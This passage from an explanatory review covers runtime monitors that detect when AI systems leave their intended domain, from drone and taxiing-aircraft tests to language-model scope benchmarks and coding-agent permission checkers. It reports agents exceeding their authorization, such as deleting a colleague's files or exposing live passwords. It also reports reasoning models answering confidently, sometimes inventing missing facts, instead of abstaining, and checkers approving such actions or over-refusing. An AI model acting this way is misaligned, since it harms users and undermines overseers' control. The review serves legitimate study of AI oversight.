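|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
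| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags are right, or about 16%. In general, if a share π of requests is out of scope, the monitor detects a share d of them and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

share of flags that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If 10% of requests were out of scope, the same monitor's flags would be right 68% of the time. On a test set where half the requests are out of scope, 95% of its flags would be right. A monitor can therefore do very well in testing and still send staff mostly false alarms in use, if out-of-scope requests are rare there. The same arithmetic applies to the classifiers that AI companies use to redirect requests to another model.

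A low share of correct flags may still be acceptable. At $5 per handover, the 495 false alarms cost $2,475, or about $26 for each of the 95 domain exits caught. That is worth paying if a missed exit costs the bank more than $26 on average. But the 590 flags take about 98 hours of staff time at ten minutes each. Employees who find that five flags in six are false may also stop reading them carefully.

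A second check on the flagged requests would help. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent, about 90 correct flags and 25 false ones would remain, so 78% of the remaining flags would be correct. Misses would rise from 5 to about 10. Two monitors that use the same model's features are unlikely to be independent, though, so the improvement could be much smaller.

For agents, false alarms also accumulate over the steps of a task. If a monitor checks every step and has a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, independently, the chance that it interrupts a 50-step task is

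1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

To interrupt only 5% of such tasks, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per step. If false alarms cluster in the same tasks, fewer tasks are interrupted. Developers can account for this clustering by calibrating on the highest score in each task instead of the score at each step. They can also check only irreversible steps. With three such steps per task, the monitor would wrongly interrupt about 3% of tasks, but the agent might do a lot of out-of-scope work before it reached one of them.

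## Flight and simulation tests of monitors on physical AI components

Researchers have tested monitors on drones, taxiing aircraft, landing systems and robots. In most of these tests, they chose how to take the system outside its domain, for example by flying it too high or covering a lens with tape. The results show how well a monitor handles those exits, but not how often a system in service would leave its domain in a way nobody thought to test.

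### Person detection on a drone

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes flights that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) made in October 2022 with a six-rotor drone much like the invented rooftop drone. The drone stood in for an air taxi, and its neural network checked the landing pad for people. The team used mannequins so that the drone would not fly over real people.

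The team based the detector's limits on the available training data and engineering judgment. They are narrower than the limits for the whole drone.

| Condition | Whole drone | Person detector | Reason for the detector's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | People look too small from higher up |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | Fast flight can blur the images |
| Camera angle | −45 to +45 degrees | −10 to +10 degrees | A tilted view changes how people look |
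| Area | The airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield | The background is plain |

One monitor compared the drone's sensor readings with these limits. Another measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a stand-in for contrast) and amount of edges. The team had chosen these four properties after interviewing experts on machine perception. If either monitor raised an alarm, the system treated the detector's output as untrustworthy and marked the video it sent to an operator on the ground.

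On six of the twelve flights, the team deliberately broke at least one limit, for example by flying at 80 meters or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. The team labeled 587 images chosen at random from 6,993. In these, the detector found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. When the team discarded the images outside the domain, these figures rose to 87% and 96%.

With fewer flights outside the domain, the starting figures would have been higher and the improvement smaller. The flights also don't show that the limits are in the right place, because the team planned none between 40 and 80 meters. The detector might already fail at 45 meters or still work at 70.

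Inside the domain, the detector still missed 13% of the mannequins, and checking the written limits can't catch those errors. Torens and colleagues suggest that a hovering drone could examine the scene several times. Three images would cut the chance of missing someone to about 0.2% if the misses were independent, but they probably aren't, because a person who blends into the concrete in one image is likely to blend into it in the next.

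For the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy barely changed, but the edge measure was at most 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 in the other images. A threshold between these values would have separated the two groups perfectly. The team had not connected the monitors to the autopilot, so the flights tested detection but not automatic handover.

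### From a written domain to RTLola checks

The checks on height, speed and camera angle ran on the drone in RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data. Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, show how to generate such checks from a formal model of the domain:

1. An engineer enters each attribute and its limits in a graphical tool. The drone's height, for example, gets limits of 20 and 50 meters and warnings at 25 and 45.
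2. The tool exports the domain as a structured text file.
3. The engineer matches each attribute to the name of a reading in the drone's log.
4. A script turns each limit into a trigger, a condition that raises an alarm.

The trigger for the upper height limit is:

`trigger alt > 230.0 "alt upper bound exceeded"`

The trigger is set at 230 meters instead of 50 because the log records altitude above sea level, and the ground there is 180 meters above sea level. At an airfield 30 meters lower, the same trigger would let the drone climb to 80 meters above the ground without an alarm. The drone's onboard system avoided this problem by subtracting the ground height given on a terrain map. A monitor can therefore enforce the wrong domain even if the written limits are correct and the script copies them accurately.

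The team checked the generated monitors on recordings from the drone flights and from a simulated Boeing 737 in which a script had pushed the autopilot past the limits. These checks show that the translation works, but the team did not measure the monitors' miss or false-alarm rates.

Some attributes can't become triggers because no sensor measures them. An engineer can write "cobblestone" into a domain, but a sensor may be unable to distinguish it from concrete. Torens and colleagues conclude that if the system can't determine whether it is inside the domain, it can't safely use the component. The same applies when a sensor fails in flight.

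### Monitoring the result instead of the conditions

A monitor doesn't always need to identify which condition has changed. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes taxi tests in which a neural network used camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centerline, and other software steered. Three monitors estimated the same distance without the network, using GPS, conventional image processing and motion sensors. The system relied on whichever monitor had the highest confidence at the time.

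The system let the aircraft continue, slowed it down or halted it, depending on its current position and where it was likely to stop. An unnecessary halt on a runway is undesirable. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. Another monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data, and its output helped determine when to resume normal taxiing.

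To provoke unsafe behavior, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The research program's website, the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, calls the network's fault a "simulated defect". Cofer does not report miss or false-alarm rates.

The three position monitors measured how far the aircraft had strayed rather than checking the time of day, so they could also catch errors whose causes nobody had anticipated. This is an advantage over checking a list of conditions, but it requires an independent measurement of the result, which DLR's drone lacked because it had no other way to find out where the people were. Cofer also questions whether engineers can always build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network.

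Engineers can also search for dangerous conditions before deployment. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes such a search for TaxiNet, a neural network used in aircraft taxiing. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. Software varied conditions such as the starting position and the time of day, then simulated 30 seconds of taxiing for each combination. In many runs the aircraft started up to 8 meters off the line and had 10 seconds to get within 1.5 meters of it. Such a search can find dangerous combinations that no engineer suspected, but only among the attributes that someone chose to vary.

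Estimating how often unforeseen exits occur would require a representative sample of ordinary operation, and someone would have to recognize the exits when they happened. DLR's twelve flights were not a random sample. Even twelve randomly sampled flights without an unforeseen exit would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 22% of flights contain one.

### Three monitors on a landing system

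*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* compares monitors for a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against the range for a normal approach. The image monitor used DLR's four image properties. A third monitor compared the network's internal features with those from its correct detections in training.

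The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which had appeared in training. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported a false one. The last column of this table is calculated from the published figures.

| Monitor | Errors caught (% of all images) | Errors missed (% of all images) | Correct answers rejected (% of all images) | Error rate among accepted images |
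|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught almost half of the network's errors, mainly because they rejected 41% of all images. They caught errors in 9.7% of all images, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors in 8.2%. The network was still wrong on more than one in six of the images the monitors accepted. The paper concludes that such systems reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

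The domain monitor did little better than chance because the network was right on 78% of images outside the domain and 80% of those inside. DLR's domain filter helped much more, probably because several of the DLR flights were far outside the limits.

A second experiment altered the images with fog, noise, excess brightness and two kinds of blur. The domain monitor could not detect these changes because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same. At the highest noise level, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The image monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. The monitor of internal features caught errors in just 4.7% of images.

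The image monitor also caught every error when the images were moderately out of focus, but it missed about 85% of the errors with a moderate "frosted" blur. DLR's success with tape over the lens is therefore weak evidence that the same measurements would detect other kinds of blur.

### Choosing a fallback with a language model

All these checks may miss a burning landing pad if the drone's position is normal and the image is clear. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) uses language models for such cases because the models' training covers far more situations than a robot's own data.

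A small model first converts a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If the embedding is too different from those of ordinary flights, the system uses a larger language model to decide whether to continue or switch to one of several prepared fallbacks. On drone hardware, the first check takes about 0.05 seconds. While the larger model runs, the drone follows a path that keeps the fallbacks within reach, so it usually slows down.

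The team proved that the drone will reach the chosen fallback area if the language model answers within a set time and the model of the drone's motion is correct. With a limit of 1.5 seconds, the drone reached the area in all 500 simulated scenarios. A planner that prepared fallback paths but did not account for the language model's delay succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that started planning only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%.

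The perfect score means that the drone reached the area the language model chose, whether or not the choice was right. In a separate test, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous cases and 10% of harmless ones. It took an average of 19 seconds to answer queries from the drone's hardware, far longer than the simulation allowed. The real flights used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which took about 3 seconds but called for a fallback in only 82% of dangerous cases and in 28% of harmless ones. Current models would probably do better, but designers still need to plan for late answers.

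In the real flights, the drone landed elsewhere when another drone occupied its landing spot. When both landing spots were occupied, it hovered in a holding zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground also triggered the first check, but the language model correctly let the drone land.

The first check can also raise false alarms in places that are new but safe. In a driving simulation, a version that compared images directly had a false-alarm rate of 5%. The rate rose to 57% when the stored images came only from routes without any of the test hazards, because the check flagged small visual differences on unfamiliar routes. Sinha and colleagues found that the version based on descriptions of objects did not have this problem.

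### Finding a safe place at run time

Sinha and colleagues chose the fallback areas by hand. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, instead finds places that match a description such as "empty flat roofs". Another model lists possible dangers, such as high temperatures or people nearby. The system compares descriptions of the surroundings with these dangers, so it can treat a ladder as safe but avoid a person standing on one.

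Most of the slow work happens before an alarm. On the test drone, finding landing points took about 6 seconds and listing dangers took 4 to 16 seconds, depending on the model. After an alarm, checking for dangers took about 0.01 seconds and planning a path took about 1.3 seconds.

In simulation, it produced safe plans for landing on a roof more than 90% of the time. When it failed, every roof had something unsafe on it. An adapted version of the earlier planner sometimes flew close to hazards such as a rooftop party. A planner that avoided every detected object often found no route.

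The accuracy of the danger check depended heavily on the embedding model. Accuracy here is the average of the share of unsafe scenes caught and the share of safe scenes accepted. Voyage AI's model scored 97% on synthetic boat scenes but 73% on data from a real four-legged robot in a room under construction, while Qwen2 scored 72% on the boat scenes and 90% on the robot data. A developer who chose between the two models using only the boat scenes would have picked the less accurate one for the robot.

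Ganai and colleagues assume that a separate monitor detects when the robot leaves its domain. If the monitor misses the exit, the robot won't use its prepared fallback. People still write the general strategies, and the system can't yet use moving fallback goals, such as a gap in traffic.

More recent work on robot arms focuses on detecting and correcting failures during a task. In *FailSafe* (2025), a second model takes control every ten steps, checks for a failure and, if it finds one, outputs corrective movements. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) presents a model that detects and explains failures but leaves recovery strategies to future work.

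Recorded failures are scarce and cover few situations, which makes these detectors hard to train. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by altering successful robot runs to create failures. This gives a detector many more examples to learn from, but only of failures the researchers knew how to create.

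## Experiments on whether language models and agents stay within their scope

An altimeter can show that a drone has left its domain, but when a language model leaves its domain, often only that model or another one can detect it. An exit can go unnoticed because nobody stated the rule (a specification failure) or because the model or its monitor didn't apply a stated rule (a detection failure). For example, if the refund agent pays a business customer, the bank may have forgotten to exclude business accounts, or the agent may have mistaken the account for a personal one. A better model can prevent the agent's error, but the bank would still have to add the missing rule.

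### Refusing unrelated requests

*OffTopicEval* tests whether agents detect questions outside the scope stated in their system prompts. Its 21 agents include a banking assistant and a medical scheduler. In each language, an agent receives 50 questions it should answer and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects that it should refuse. It gets each exam question in a plain and a disguised version, and most models refuse far fewer of the disguised ones.

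The combined score is the harmonic mean of two rates:

score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

A is the share of in-scope questions that the agent accepts, and R is the average of its refusal rates on plain and disguised out-of-scope questions. For Qwen-3 235B, a model that anyone can download, A is 99.05% in English, and the refusal rates are 99.32% on plain questions and 28.70% on disguised ones. R is therefore 64.01%, and the score, which is the harmonic mean of A and R, is 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01) ≈ 77.77. An agent that accepts everything or refuses everything scores zero.

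The score depends heavily on the mix of requests, because disguised questions make up half of R. If only 1 in 100 out-of-scope requests were disguised, Qwen-3 235B would score about 98.8 with the same refusal rates.

| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain questions refused | Disguised questions refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |
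| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |

These figures are dated, since all the models are from 2025 or earlier, and the best commercial models already scored close to perfect on the test. The exam questions are easy to tell apart from an agent's normal work, so a high refusal rate is weak evidence of how an agent would handle close cases such as the unrecognized $40 charge.

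Adding a reminder to follow the system prompt after each user message raised Llama-3.3's score from 53.9 to 95.0, but the same reminder cut Gemma-3 27B's acceptance of in-scope questions from 74% to 37%. Llama-3.3 also refused less often after a mistake. As a human-resources assistant, it normally refused 99.6% of plain unrelated questions, but only 53% after accepting one disguised question in the same conversation. Gemma-3 showed no such drop on plain questions.

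### Requests that are only partly in scope

A single customer message can contain requests both inside and outside an agent's scope. For example, someone might report a duplicate charge to a bank's refund agent and ask in the same message whether to pay off a loan early. The agent should handle the charge and hand over the loan question, so it would be wrong to answer both or refuse both.

In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on requests that each involved at least two rules. They generated 30 fictional companies with 882 rules in total, and put each company's rules in a chatbot's system prompt. They wrote 900 requests and decided in advance what each reply had to include and avoid. A reply counted as wrong if it failed on either.

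Five of the models also answered simpler versions of the requests, each involving only one rule. They made errors on 2% to 4% of the simple versions but on 16% to 49% of the combined ones. In 14% to 43% of cases, a model handled every rule correctly alone but failed on the combination, so errors on the separate rules don't explain the gap. Seven of the nine models did worst on requests where the chatbot had to ask for something before it could answer.

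These rates don't apply to ordinary traffic, because language models wrote the requests and judged the replies, and Liu and colleagues chose combinations likely to expose errors. But they also examined 1,000 human-labeled cases from deployed chatbots. Almost half involved more than one rule, and those cases were about three times as likely to go wrong as the others. In a small test of three public chatbots run for cities, 44 of 90 replies to combined requests were wrong.

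These are failures of detection, since each test chatbot was given all its company's rules. They suggest that newer models can recognize a single limit fairly reliably but still have trouble telling where in a request that limit falls.

### Training the limit into the model

Developers can also try to restrict which tasks the model itself will do. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared several ways of doing this on small models. In one experiment, they trained Mistral-7B to do language tasks, such as summarizing and judging the tone of a review, and to refuse math and program-execution tasks. They then tested it on other kinds of forbidden tasks, such as answering biology questions or writing a recipe.

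| Method | Allowed tasks wrongly refused | Forbidden tasks refused, kinds seen in training | Forbidden tasks refused, other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning on example refusals | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce a fixed refusal. Preference training shows it a good and a bad reply to each request, and a probe is a small separate network that reads the model's internal activity and decides whether to accept the request. Circuit breakers change that activity. If r(x) is the model's internal activity for request x before training and r′(x) is the activity afterward, training tries to make two quantities small:

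- for allowed requests, ‖r(x) − r′(x)‖²
- for forbidden requests, max(0, cos(r(x), r′(x)))

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Training therefore preserves the model's activity for allowed requests and scrambles it for forbidden ones, which disrupts the output. A bank that used this method would still need software to recognize the disrupted output and send the customer to an employee.

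Models trained with any of the methods refused at least 95% of forbidden tasks of the kinds they had seen in training. Refusal rates for other kinds of forbidden task ranged from 28% to 91%, and simple fine-tuning did worse than the prompt alone. Yunis and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked better when the examples of forbidden tasks were more varied.

The probe generalized best in this experiment but wrongly refused 19% of allowed tasks. At that rate, if the refund agent received 9,900 legitimate messages, the probe would hand over about 1,900 of them. The study's models had at most about 8 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates are out of date.

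### Reading the limit from the model's activity

A monitor can also read the model's activity without changing it. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) built one that needs only in-scope examples. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that translate a model's activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognizable ideas such as "financial transactions".

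At each layer of the language model, the monitor discards features that are common in all kinds of text and keeps the ten strongest of the rest. From in-scope examples, it estimates p(j | i), the probability that feature j appears in the next layer when feature i appears in the current one. It then scores a new text by averaging −log p(j | i) over all such pairs. With natural logarithms, a pair with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.001 contributes 6.9. A high score means that the model is processing the text in an unusual way for that domain.

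They tested the monitor on Gemma 2, a 2024 model family, and compared it with a method that requires a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on in-scope text. In one test, they treated one news topic as in scope and three others as out of scope, and set the threshold to catch 95% of the out-of-scope articles. On the smaller Gemma model, the monitor wrongly flagged 3% to 51% of in-scope articles, depending on the topic, while the comparison method flagged 67% to 80%. But the comparison method was much better at rejecting texts from entirely different sources.

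The monitor did worst on a set of short requests with 150 narrow purposes, including banking questions. When set to catch 95% of the out-of-scope requests, it also wrongly flagged 83% of the in-scope ones with the smaller model and 48% with the larger. Shaheen and Mendelson think this happens because the features are too coarse, so different purposes activate many of the same ones. The refund agent's scope depends on similarly fine distinctions.

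Some of the apparent misses occurred because the scope wasn't specified precisely enough. When only business news was in scope, the monitor accepted an article about the computer maker Gateway's quarterly loss, which the dataset labels as science and technology. A reader could reasonably put the article under either heading. Somebody has to decide whether such articles are in scope before improving the monitor can settle these cases.

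### Whether reasoning training harms abstention

A request can be in scope and still lack the information needed to answer it. If a customer writes "You charged me twice" and the account shows three possible duplicates, the refund agent should ask which one she means. Researchers call it abstention when a model asks for clarification, says it doesn't know, or declines to give a definite answer. The theory of when to abstain assumes a usable estimate of confidence, and these experiments test whether language models abstain when their confidence is low.

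*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question asks for a dog's dose from a prescription in milligrams per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Models trained to reason step by step did 24% worse on average than the models they were built from, even in math and science. Their reasoning often expressed doubt, but they still gave a definite answer.

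*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that the 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models. Its explanation is that training which rewards only correct final answers discourages models from declining to answer. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both receive no reward, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than declining.

More recent evidence supports the finding but suggests that reasoning itself isn't the cause. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six pairs of models and also found that reasoning training made abstention worse relative to answering. The reasoning models abstained less reliably than the 83 people in an accompanying experiment. The models typically noted the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning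 but kept going, sometimes inventing the missing number. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that such models can recognize an unsolvable problem internally without saying so.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four small models with a reward that discourages this:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × c − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

Here c is 1 if the model correctly answers or abstains and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in its reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. A model that first mentions missing information in sentence 5 and correctly abstains gets a reward of about 0.92 if it stops after sentence 6, but 0.625 if it continues to sentence 20. Training with this reward improved abstention by about 15% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 percentage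 points.

A simpler reward for correctness alone also improved abstention, because about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable and abstaining on them counted as correct. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, went further by rewarding a 3-billion-parameter model for identifying what was missing. The model became competitive with much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1, on unanswerable questions.

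Reasoning also has mixed effects on refusing out-of-scope requests. *OffTopicEval* tested seven sizes of Qwen-3 with and without reasoning. On average, reasoning lowered the refusal rate for plain unrelated questions from 70% to 50%, but it raised the 30B model's rate from 82% to 99.5%. All the paired comparisons use models that anyone can download, most of them small, so they don't show how reasoning training has affected today's leading commercial models.

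### Actions that go beyond the request

An agent carrying out a legitimate request can do more than the user wanted. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks and counted their unauthorized actions, such as deleting unrelated files. The benchmark has 500 scenarios, and a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports about 7,500 runs in total. Agents that usually act without asking, such as Claude Code, took many more unauthorized actions than OpenHands, which asks before continuing.

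Claude Code never overstepped in the paired scenarios when the prompt stated what it was authorized to do. When Qu and colleagues removed only that statement, it overstepped in 17.1% of them. They conclude that agents follow stated limits instead of inferring limits from the task. A benchmark that always states the scope will therefore miss failures that occur when users leave it out.

*SNARE* (2026) found unauthorized extra actions in 19.5% of harmless tasks across 20 combinations of agent and model. In one task, all four agents tested exposed the passwords of a live system when the user had asked them only to move a database to a new format. But the benchmark's scenarios are designed to provoke this behavior, so the rate in everyday use may be much lower.

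### Three coding agents and their permission checkers

Some coding agents have a monitor for this problem, a separate permission checker that is usually a language model. In "auto mode", the checker approves or blocks the agent's proposed actions so that the user doesn't have to. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code.

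Each agent carried out 128 maintenance tasks, such as canceling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. For each task, the benchmark lists the objects the agent may change, and an action is out of scope if it affects anything else. The agents also faced 244 tests with prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in the data an agent reads. All 143 out-of-scope actions occurred during the ordinary maintenance tasks.

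The checkers approved most of the out-of-scope actions. Claude Code's checker blocked 11 of 24 out-of-scope actions (46%) and 37% of authorized ones. Qwen Code's blocked 7 of 35 (20%) and 31%, and Codex's blocked 6 of 84 (7%) and 10%. None of the three blocked the two kinds of action at significantly different rates. The figures can't be used to rank the products, because each checker judged only its own agent's actions.

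The agents rarely exceeded their scope when the request specified its target. When the request gave only a range of work tickets, without the word "my", between 31% and 75% of requests led to an out-of-scope proposal. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets but didn't specify whose files. The benchmark allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting a colleague's, and the checker approved the proposal.

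Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke only rules of this kind, which appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. The same command could be right for one user and wrong for another, and the checker had no information to distinguish the two cases. Most of the "misses" therefore occurred because the rules had not been specified, although a cautious checker could have asked the user.

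If a rule is missing, a better monitor shouldn't help much. The team tested this by resubmitting the recorded actions to monitors that used stronger models. Misses rose slightly for Codex, from 77 to 82 of 84, and for Qwen Code, from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to do the detailed check and the product treats a refusal as a block. On the prompt-injection tests, Claude Code's false alarms rose from 23 to 134 of 224 authorized actions. In a separate comparison of nine models, showing the checker the tools' output and each target's owner and status barely changed the overall miss rate, which went from 58% to 59%.

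### Stating the missing rules

The team then extended each request with one sentence that stated the permitted environment, owner and software component, or named the protected branches of a code repository. The checkers judged the same recorded actions again.

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, rules stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
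| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The original-request figures differ slightly from the first run because the checkers are inconsistent. Claude Code's checker approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions. The improvement is far larger than that variation. Stating the rules reduced both misses and false alarms, whereas changing a monitor's threshold normally reduces one and increases the other. The fall in Codex's false alarms could, however, be due to chance.

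Clear rules also changed what the agents tried to do. In the original runs of the 128 maintenance tasks, 91 of 384 ended with out-of-scope changes. When all three agents repeated the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no action that the team labeled out of scope. The share of runs that ended in exactly the right state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Qwen Code improved only from 21% to 49%, partly because it kept trying to write to memory files it wasn't allowed to change.

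The main caveat is that the team derived the stated rules from the benchmark's answer key, so the rules covered every distinction that the scoring would later make. Real users don't have an answer key, and the experiment didn't test partial or mistaken rules. Yang and colleagues cite another experiment that clarified only which environment the user meant. Agents in that experiment still chose wrong targets in 40% to 49% of the runs that changed anything. The benchmark also leaves its requests ambiguous on purpose, so the original miss rates probably overstate the problem for users who write more precisely.

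The result suggests that the refund agent would benefit more from a detailed profile than from a more powerful monitor. An employee might tell the agent to close last week's duplicate-charge cases and forget to exclude those a colleague is still investigating. A standing rule that the agent may close only cases assigned to the person asking would protect the colleague's cases, but someone at the bank would have to think of that rule beforehand.

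### Errors that remained after the rules were clear

The remaining misses are a more direct measure of how well the checkers detect violations. Some checkers had the rule but weren't given the facts needed to apply it. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the job's owner appears in the output of an earlier search. Claude Code's and Qwen Code's checkers don't read such output, which explains six of their nine remaining misses. In the comparison of nine models, the miss rate on job cancellations was 60% when the models were given the rules without the output, and 4% when they were given both. The extra information had barely helped when the models weren't given the rules.

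Codex's checker failed in a different way, by approving some actions despite rating their authorization as low. It rates both how well the user has authorized an action and how risky the action is. In the second run with stated rules, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. It blocked all 46 of these that it also rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually commenting that the action was small or reversible. If it had blocked every action with a low authorization rating, it would have missed 6 of the 84 actions instead of 22. Yang and colleagues don't report how many authorized actions such a rule would also have blocked.

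## Experiments on the handover: people and second models as the fallback

Even a monitor that detects every domain exit is useful only if the fallback can handle the case. If the fallback is a person or a second language model, only tests can show whether it can.

### Why people make poor standby operators

Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument against relying on a person as the fallback in *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that operators who monitor an automated industrial plant lose their skills without practice, yet need more skill than usual when they have to take over in an emergency. They also lose track of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to a sudden failure doesn't have that time.

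Bainbridge also cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events beyond about half an hour. An automatic alarm can detect the events instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

The same could happen at a bank with a refund agent. Employees who used to handle refunds themselves can judge the agent's proposals, but later employees may only ever have approved them. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, and the bank could similarly have employees process some ordinary refunds from start to finish. She argued from scattered studies and did not test how often the fallback fails.

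### How long drivers take to respond

Driving researchers have often measured how quickly people take over from an automated car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Takeover time is measured from the car's request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The studies reported 520 average times for different conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

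The next table shows how much the average changed when experimenters varied one condition at a time.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Looking at something else, with hands free | +0.29 s |
| A request to take over, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
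| Request by sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a later review, warns that takeover time has so many closely connected influences that their separate effects are hard to compare across studies.

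A slow response can still be a good one. Drivers with more time often use it to check their mirrors or adjust their position, while some studies found that rushed drivers braked or steered dangerously hard. Takeover time is also measured only up to the driver's first action, which may come before the driver understands the situation.

For safety, the slowest drivers matter more than the average. In the earlier example of a car approaching a wall at 20 m/s, a driver who takes 2.72 seconds needs about 94 meters to respond and stop. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for takeovers that weren't urgent. A driver who took 25.7 seconds would need 554 meters.

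Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much advance notice is safe. Crashes depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and their averages left out participants who never responded. Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car.

### People who approve an agent's actions

An employee who reviews an agent's proposal usually has more time than a driver, but may still make the wrong decision. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

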